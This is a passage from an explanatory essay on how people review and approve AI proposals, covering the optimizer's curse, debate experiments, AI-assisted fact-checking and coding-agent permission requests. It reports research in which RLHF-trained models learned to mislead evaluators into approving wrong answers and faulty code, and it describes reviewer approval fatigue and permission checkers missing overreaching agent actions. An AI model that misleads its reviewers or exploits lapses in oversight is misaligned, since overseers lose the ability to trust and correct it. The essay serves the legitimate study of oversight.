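| Options | Gain when quality varies | Overestimate when quality varies | Overestimate when all are equally good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.85 |
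| 5 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 1.16 |
| 10 | 1.09 | 1.09 | 1.54 |

The last column comes from Smith and Winkler's paper, as reproduced by Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*. For true quality with standard deviation τ and errors with standard deviation σ, the general formulas are

gain = m × τ² / √(τ² + σ²)

overestimate = m × σ² / √(τ² + σ²)

where m is the figure in the last column. Adding options increases both. Judging them more carefully reduces σ, which increases the gain and shrinks the overestimate.

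The curse holds for any errors that average zero, not just those that follow a bell curve, and Ben-Haim gives a short proof. The chosen option scores at least as high as the truly best option but is no better in reality, so it must be overrated by at least as much. The truly best option is overrated by zero on average, so the chosen one is overrated by zero or more on average.

People can overestimate the option they choose even when they usually choose the best one. Smith and Winkler considered three options with evenly spaced true values and estimation errors that had a standard deviation of 1. In a correction, Smith and Winkler (2007) reported that their original figures for this case were much too low. With gaps of 1 between the true values, people would choose the best option 73% of the time and overestimate its value by 0.54, not 0.22. With gaps of 2, they would choose the best option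 92% of the time and still overestimate their choice by 0.21.

Shared errors weaken the curse. If someone overestimates all five treatments because they expect better weather than the plants will get, that mistake doesn't affect which treatment looks best. The person is still too optimistic, but a longer list doesn't add to that optimism.

Auctions show a closely related effect, the winner's curse, in which the highest bidder tends to be the one who most overestimated the prize. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) reports that when students bid on a jar worth $8.00, the winning bid averaged $10.01. In other experiments, groups of three or four bidders made some profit, while groups of six or seven lost money. The comparison with AI suggestions is imperfect because each bidder makes a separate estimate and competes with the others.

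The image-labelling experiments don't test the curse directly, because participants reported the chance that their answer was right, not how good it was. To test it directly, researchers could ask people to score every option before choosing, then compare the chosen option's score with its measured quality.

### Correcting the score

The remedy is to move each score towards the average before relying on it:

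corrected score = average + r × (score − average)

Here r is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences, τ² / (τ² + σ²). In the example with five options, r is 0.5.

Suppose the plant worker is comparing five treatments. Past treatments have saved an average of 50 plants out of 100, with a standard deviation of 10, and the errors in the worker's estimates have the same standard deviation. The worker estimates that the most promising treatment will save 66 plants. The corrected estimate is 50 + 0.5 × 16, or 58.

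The worker can estimate r from past decisions. If treatments that looked 20 plants better than average turned out to be 10 better, r is about 0.5. Records of the chosen treatments are enough, provided the worker wrote down each estimate before seeing the result.

When all the estimates are equally reliable, the correction makes the person's expectations more realistic but doesn't change which option ranks first. It can change the choice when some estimates are more reliable than others. If another treatment is estimated to save 62 plants, and the error in that estimate has a standard deviation of only 5, its r is 0.8 and its corrected estimate is about 60. The worker should choose it over the treatment originally estimated to save 66.

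Estimates are well calibrated if treatments given the same estimate do as well, on average, as that estimate predicts. The worker's original estimates were right on average for treatments of any given quality, but they weren't well calibrated, because treatments that the worker expected to save 66 plants saved only 58. Picking the highest of several well-calibrated estimates doesn't lead to the curse, as long as each estimate already takes account of the information behind the others.

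The average and r are hard to know. In a discussion of *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, an essay about Smith and Winkler's paper, one reader objects that the corrected figures still depend on earlier estimates and might hide old mistakes. Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues (2025), who work on online experiments at Meta, also warn in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* that such corrections are sensitive to the starting assumptions. Correcting estimates with some confidence takes a long record of similar treatments, which someone judging an unfamiliar kind of proposal doesn't have. However, leaving the highest score uncorrected amounts to assuming that it contains no error.

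### A list length for people with limited attention

Neither model includes the effort of reading a list. *Right-Sizing Communication and Recommendation Set Size in AI-Assisted Search* (Dong, Jhunjhunwala and Kanoria, 2026) includes it in a model of shopping with an AI assistant. The shopper describes what they want, the AI recommends n products, and the shopper picks one.

The model represents the shopper's tastes and each product as directions in a space with d dimensions, one for each feature that matters. The closer the two directions are, the better the product suits the shopper, on a scale from −1 to 1. A more precise description takes more effort. The AI correctly works out how likely each possible taste is, given the description, and draws its recommendations independently from those possibilities. The shopper always recognises the best product on the list. Their overall benefit is

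match with the best product − λₛ × ln n − λ_c × information in the description

where λₛ is the cost of searching the list and λ_c is the cost of describing one's tastes.

Dong and colleagues found that costlier searching calls for shorter lists and more precise descriptions, while costlier describing calls for the opposite. If describing is difficult enough, the shopper should say nothing and browse. For that case, when d is large, the best list length is about

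n = e^(αd), where α = ½ ln(½ + √(¼ + 1/c²)) and c = d × λₛ

With 15 features, this gives 36 products when c = 1 but only 4 when c = 2. Doubling the cost of searching therefore cuts the list by almost nine-tenths. (Dong and colleagues' own example of 15 products for d = 15 and α = 0.15 seems to be a slip, since the formula gives 9.)

The result changes if the AI can keep its recommendations closer to the shopper's description. When products have many features, the shopper should then either describe their tastes in detail and receive one product or say nothing and search a list, whichever is easier. One answer can also be best when describing is easy, because assessing even a second option takes effort. Dong and colleagues give the example of a long research report, which few people would want to read in several versions.

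The code and email experiments support the idea that the best number of options depends on how much effort it takes to judge each one. *Pairwise Beats All-at-Once* (2026) describes a similar principle in consumer research, where people seriously consider fewer brands when each takes more effort to evaluate.

The evidence is less favourable to a logarithmic search cost. A logarithmic form would mean that going from one option to three adds more effort than going from three to six. In the email experiment, going from one phrase to three added 21 seconds per email, and going from three to six added 38. The 21-second increase could be due to chance, and these times include writing as well as reading. Still, the pattern looks more like effort that rises steadily with each option.

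It is also unrealistic to assume that recommendations are independent for many current systems. Their answers often share the same faults, and a system with this problem hasn't correctly worked out the possibilities.

Of the model's assumptions, the one that people always recognise the best option fits the experiments worst, because people often passed over the right answer when it was on the list. Shoppers may be better at recognising the best option because they are judging their own tastes, but Song and colleagues assume that people make mistakes about those too. Assuming that people choose perfectly and assuming that search cost grows logarithmically with list length both make long lists look better than they are, so the model's recommended lists are probably too long.

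## People who review and approve AI proposals

A person who reviews an AI's proposals often can't recognise the best option, and sometimes couldn't do the task themselves. Suppose the plant clinic uses an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks by itself, to write software that orders treatments from suppliers. The agent proposes a plan, writes the code and requests access to the clinic's bank account. The clinic's manager, who can't program, has to approve or reject each step.

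The manager has a harder task than someone naming a plant in an experiment. There is no answer key, so the manager may never find out which approvals were mistakes and can't learn from them. The agent's proposal also comes with an argument for it, unlike a disease name on a list. If the manager asks for three versions of the software, all three may have the same fault because the same model wrote them. There may also be no acceptable version among them, just as the person in a police photograph may not be in the database.

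Offering more options can make a reviewer more likely to approve a faulty program. Suppose a reviewer wrongly approves 30% of faulty programs. If the agent offers three faulty programs and the reviewer judges each independently, the chance that at least one looks acceptable is 1 − 0.7³, or 66%. With five, it is 83%. The faulty program that looks best may also be the one whose faults are hardest to see, which is a form of the optimizer's curse.

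That calculation is a worst case. If all the programs have the same fault, and the reviewer notices it either in all of them or in none, the chance stays at 30%. Comparing the programs might also reveal a fault that the reviewer would otherwise miss. And extra versions are worth having if they often include a good program when the first is bad.

### Two opposed arguments or one adviser

One way to help people judge work they couldn't do themselves is *debate*, in which two AIs argue for opposite answers and a person decides between them. Researchers usually compare it with *consultancy*, in which a single AI argues for one answer. They normally assign that AI the wrong answer half the time.

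In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), people answered questions about a story that only the debaters or the adviser could read. They answered more accurately with debate than with a single adviser. They were best calibrated when the debaters were human, when their confidence and accuracy differed by an average of 11 points. But in every version, people who were 90–100% sure were overconfident. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) tested AI debaters with 21 human judges. The judges' accuracy and calibration varied less with debate than with a single adviser, because judges differed greatly in how well they resisted an adviser who was wrong.

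Debaters who have read a story hidden from the judge can give the judge new facts, but a reviewer may already have all the relevant documents and still not understand them. Two newer studies used real-world questions. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, had 68 people judge claims about COVID-19. Half the participants held mainstream scientific views about the disease and half were sceptical of those views. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, recruited 507 people for five experiments on little-known scientific and technological developments. People chose between two statements, one of them true, before and after reading the AI's arguments.

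| Experiment | Accuracy before → after debate | Accuracy before → after one adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | 63% → 70% | 61% → 60% |
| Carro and colleagues | 41% → 58% | 51% → 49% |

A single adviser can also make people surer of their mistakes. In the experiment by Rahman and colleagues, some people with mainstream views were wrong both before and after the advice. Their confidence rose by 20 points with one adviser and by 10 with debate.

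Rahman and colleagues also measured calibration with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a stated probability and the truth. Lower scores are better, and someone who always said 50% would score 0.25. People scored 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after hearing one adviser, so with one adviser they would have scored better by always saying 50%. They were overconfident in both cases, especially when they were more than 80% sure.

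The experiment by Carro and colleagues is better evidence that debate corrects some mistaken first answers than that it beats a single adviser. The percentages imply that 92 people judged a debate and 80 heard a single adviser. The debate group started below the 50% expected from guessing, and its final score of 58% is not reliably above 50%. The final 9-point difference between the groups could also be due to chance.

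A more basic problem with the comparison is that the adviser was wrong half the time, which makes it useless, and nobody would knowingly employ one like it. Rahman and colleagues' published results imply that people ended up right in 84% of sessions when the adviser was right and 37% when it was wrong. If people reacted the same way to an adviser that was right 70% of the time, they would score about 70%, the same as with debate. With an adviser that was right 90% of the time, they would score 79%, compared with 90% if they accepted everything it told them.

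*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reports a more realistic test, in which the chatbot GPT-3.5 chose its own answers and was right on 75% of questions. The 192 participants each answered four two-choice questions on law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. They first answered alone and were right 55% of the time. Then they questioned the chatbot and answered again. Half of them read the chatbot's arguments for both answers before questioning it.

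People who read both arguments scored 73% and those who didn't scored 69%, a difference that could be due to chance. Only the second group did reliably worse than the chatbot alone. In an unplanned analysis, reading both arguments helped on the questions that the chatbot got wrong. But people who read both had worse Brier scores. They moved less towards the chatbot's answer, so they may have been too cautious rather than overconfident.

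Each participant faced one question that the chatbot had got wrong when the researchers tested it, and only 72 of the 192 answered it correctly. In 20 of those 72 cases, the chatbot gave the right answer this time. In another 40, people got it to contradict itself or pieced the answer together from its replies. Careful questioning can therefore expose an AI's mistakes, but most participants didn't manage this.

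In a second study by Recchia and colleagues, people checked answers from GPT-4 by searching the internet. They became more confident in the answers, including the wrong ones.

How an argument is presented can also affect the verdict. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people judge debates about detective puzzles. Changing one side's style of argument moved verdicts towards that side by 8.6 percentage points on average, whether it accused the culprit or an innocent suspect.

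### Helping people check facts

Reviewers may need help checking a proposal more than they need arguments about it. Researchers at Google DeepMind call it *amplified oversight* when people use AI to help them supervise other AI. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Human-AI Complementarity* with 1,918 sentences written by Google's chatbot Gemini. People recruited online judged whether each sentence was accurate.

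An AI fact-checker searched the web and rated every sentence 50 times. Jain and colleagues used its most common rating as its answer and the share of ratings that matched it as its confidence. The AI was right for 87.7% of the sentences, compared with 80.6% for the majority vote of several people.

On the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, people's majority vote was right 71.3% of the time, compared with 60.5% for the AI. Using people's answers for these sentences and the AI's for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. Agreement between a model's repeated answers is weak evidence that an answer is right, but here it was good enough to identify the sentences that people should answer.

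Jain and colleagues then tried nine ways of helping people with those difficult sentences. The table shows how often individual raters were right with some of these methods.

| What raters saw | When the AI's rating was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 71% | 62% |
| Search results and quotations | 79% | 64% |
| The same, with the AI's reasoning and verdict | 86% | Reliably worse than no help |
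| All of these and the AI's confidence | 84% | Reliably worse than no help |
| Two explanations for opposite verdicts | No reliable change | No reliable change |

Search results and quotations were the only kind of help that reliably raised accuracy overall, from 69.3% to 73.3%. (The table suggests that accuracy without help was nearer 67%, which would make the gain 6 points.) The AI's reasoning and verdict helped most when the AI was right, but misled people when it was wrong. This fits the warning in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), another paper on amplified oversight, that people given an answer with a persuasive explanation might always defer to the AI.

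Showing raters two opposed explanations, a short form of debate, removed the over-reliance but also the benefit. Jain and colleagues suggest that raters may have ignored the explanations. These raters could search the web themselves, so the AI's arguments probably added less than in the experiments where only the debaters had read the story.

When raters had quotations to help them and several voted on each sentence, the combined accuracy of people and AI rose from 89.3% to 91.3%. Part of this gain may have come from practice, because people from earlier rounds could take part again. In a later round, practised raters, apparently without AI help, brought combined accuracy to 90.3%.

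In that later round, the quotations no longer made a reliable difference. The version with the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence made people less accurate than having no help. A display that helps new reviewers may therefore need to change as they improve, and an organisation that tests it only once won't notice when it starts to make them less accurate.

### Answers trained to win approval

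Reviewers' approval can also affect the proposals they see later. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF, people rate a model's answers, a second program learns to predict the ratings, and developers train the model to produce answers that this program scores highly. If people approve convincing mistakes, the training may reward the model for making them.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether this happens. They trained one model to answer questions about long stories and another to write programs. For the stories, they used two versions of the rating predictor, one built for this task and one from general chatbot ratings. They rewarded the coding model for passing the two simplest tests of each program, because evaluators in a pilot study had mostly run a few simple tests.

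Then 35 people experienced in reading and question-answering had three minutes to judge each answer about a story, and 10 students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge each program. They didn't know whether an answer came from before or after the training.

| Task | Change in approval rate | Wrong answers approved, before → after training |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, task-specific ratings | +6 points | 41% → 65% |
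| Stories, general ratings | +9 points | 47% → 70% |
| Programs | +14 points | 30% → 48% |

The training barely made the answers more accurate, but it made people approve more of the wrong ones. For the stories, more evaluators were completely sure that wrong answers were correct. The students were seldom completely sure that a faulty program worked, but more often 75% sure. They spent slightly longer on each program after the training and wrote slightly more tests, so they hadn't become lazier. A reviewer who approves 48% of faulty programs has an 86% chance of finding at least one of three such programs acceptable, if the judgments are independent.

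In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts), Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll re-examined the code behind the experiment. They found that the program predicting the ratings never saw the stories, so it couldn't reward correct answers. The model being trained usually saw only the beginning of a story, and in about 87% of cases that wasn't enough to answer the question. The model therefore had little to learn except how to sound right. The training also cut off about a third of the programming problems.

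When Chandna, Fluri and Carroll used a newer model, gave it the full stories and made some smaller changes, training raised its accuracy from 49% to 72%. They reran only the version with general ratings and didn't repeat the tests with human evaluators. When they gave the newer model the cut stories, it learned little, but its accuracy no longer fell as its reward rose, so the original result depended on more than the missing text.

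A version of the critique posted on the forum LessWrong, *Is the evidence in Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans*, includes a reply from the original team. They say that cutting long texts is common in such training and that they withheld the stories because real evaluators don't have time to check long documents.

Developers should give their evaluators the full text when they can, and the figures in the table are little evidence of how often today's chatbots mislead people. But the clinic's manager, who can't read code, is much like a rater who hasn't seen the story. If developers train an agent on that manager's approvals, they can't expect the training to reward working code over well-explained code.

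### Approving patches and agents' requests

Software developers now regularly review AI proposals. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), some coding agents request approval before every action, while others request it for a whole plan. Many show a proposed change as a *diff*, which displays the lines the agent would add or remove. Some let the developer edit the proposal or comment on it instead of just accepting or rejecting it.

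The AI company Anthropic reports in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approve 97% of permission requests. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, cites an earlier figure of 93%. One participant described clicking through repeated requests without looking closely.

Most requests are for routine commands, so a high approval rate doesn't necessarily mean that reviewers are careless. Testing whether they are paying attention requires requests that are known to be bad. The website Hyrax reports such a test, apparently from Anthropic's own data. Testers blocked only 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), and the rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. This matches what Anthropic calls "approval fatigue" in *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Zelun Tony Zhang similarly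 found, in experiments on simpler tasks, that people over-relied on AI more when decisions were hard and after repeated use (*Using Imperfect AI to Support High-Stakes Decisions*, 2025).

An automatic checker blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands. Anthropic had a commercial reason to publicise this, as it was making automatic approval the default for many customers. *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026) reports that the automatic checkers in three widely used coding agents wrongly approved 54–93% of actions that went beyond what the user had asked for. A checker that recognises dangerous commands may miss such actions, because a command can be harmless in general and still be something the user never wanted.

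Hyrax also reports that users reject 39% of the agent's plans, and infers that developers read plans carefully but approve single requests by reflex. That is plausible, but plans may also be wrong more often than single commands, and users may reject a plan just to ask for changes.

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a survey of developers, found no sign that people who give agents more freedom check them more carefully in other ways. Greater autonomy instead went with more approval without close review in 48 of 77 comparisons, and with greater use of safeguards in none of 110. Careful code review generally didn't carry over to requests for approval, except for reading diffs, perhaps because a diff gives people something concrete to check. The correlations between autonomy and approval without close review were modest, at 0.16 to 0.43, and a survey can't show what caused them.

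A developer can also ask for several *patches*, or proposed changes to the code, and keep the best. No published experiment seems to compare this with reviewing a single patch. The closest evidence is the IBM experiment, in which engineers with five AI translations of a program did no better than engineers with one and found the work harder. Automated tests could make the choice easier, since a computer can run them on every patch. But tests can't show which patch is best when several pass them all, and some faulty programs in the experiment by Wen and colleagues passed every test the evaluators wrote.

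### Evidence for practical proposals

Asking people to answer before they see the AI's options has had mixed results. Jain and colleagues cite earlier work in which making an initial decision reduced over-reliance on AI. But everyone in the first study by Recchia and colleagues answered first, and on average they still did worse than the chatbot. Someone who is right 55% of the time on two-choice questions is barely better than chance, so their first answer gives them little basis for disagreeing with the AI.

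People can also write down their reasoning and ask the AI to comment on it. *AI, Help Me Think* (Reicherts, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared this with ordinary recommendations in an investment task with 21 people. The comments led to slightly better decisions, while the recommendations took less effort and gave people more new ideas. Participants were evenly split on which they preferred.

A reviewer who can't do the task can still decide in advance what an acceptable proposal must do. For example, the clinic's manager could write that the software may not spend more than $500 a day or pay a new supplier without asking. This is an inference from the studies, none of which tested it on reviewers like the manager.

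The case for **including a "reject all" option** is also inferred, because the debate experiments always offered one right answer and so didn't test what happens when both are wrong. Offering the option isn't enough, since passport officers could answer "none" and still often picked a wrong face. In the photo-sorting experiment by Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez, however, people did better when they had to choose from the list. The option is more valuable when bad proposals are common or when approving one would do serious harm.

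Drawing options from differently built systems should reduce shared errors, though the earlier comparisons of language models show that even models from different companies often make the same mistakes. Carro and colleagues tested a related idea on AI judges. When seven judges built on various models discussed a debate, their accuracy rose from 58% to 64%. When all seven used the same model, it went from 51% to 48%, a drop that could be due to chance. But the judges in the mixed panels also had different invented personal backgrounds, and the experiment varied the judges rather than the proposals. Nobody seems to have tested whether human reviewers choose better among proposals from different systems.

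There is more direct evidence for using several human reviewers. Carro and colleagues combined the separate judgments of people who had read the same debate, and the accuracy of the majority vote rose from 43% before the debate to 63% after it. In a related experiment, letting people discuss the debate afterwards did not improve their accuracy. When Jain and colleagues gave raters quotations, individuals were right on 75% of the difficult sentences, while the majority vote was right on 85%.

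The direct evidence is mixed on whether it helps to show reviewers where the options differ. Debate shows these differences and sometimes helps, but the two opposed explanations that Jain and colleagues tested did not. In the film-review experiments, disagreement made people less willing to follow the AI whether it was right or wrong. Reviewers probably also need a way to settle the disagreement. For example, if two versions of the clinic's software order different amounts for the same stock, the manager can check which amount is right without reading any code. The success of showing quotations without a verdict supports this approach, but only by analogy.

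An organisation can measure its reviewers by planting proposals it knows are bad and counting how many they catch. The test of dangerous commands shows why this is better than counting approvals, since a 97% approval rate doesn't show whether people would notice a dangerous request. Speed is also a poor measure, because a reviewer can be fast by approving everything.

An organisation can learn something from people's stated confidence in their judgments, but not enough to rely on it alone. In a study by Carro and colleagues, people who had read debates were right 61% of the time overall, and 75% of the time when their confidence was at least 85 out of 100. Only 28% of their judgments were that confident.

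The test must include good proposals too, or a reviewer could get a perfect score by rejecting everything. It also needs enough cases to estimate how often reviewers catch errors. If a reviewer catches 10 of 20 seeded errors, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 28% to 72%. With 50 out of 100, the range narrows to about 40–60%. Reviewers who know that errors are common may look harder than usual, so an organisation should mix rare seeded errors into ordinary work. It should remove any that reviewers miss before they do harm.

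Measurement alone won't necessarily make reviewers better. Sieck and Arkes improved people's judgments by giving them a strong form of feedback on their calibration, so it may help to tell reviewers what they missed and how sure they had been. This approach is untested on someone approving an agent's fiftieth request of the day.
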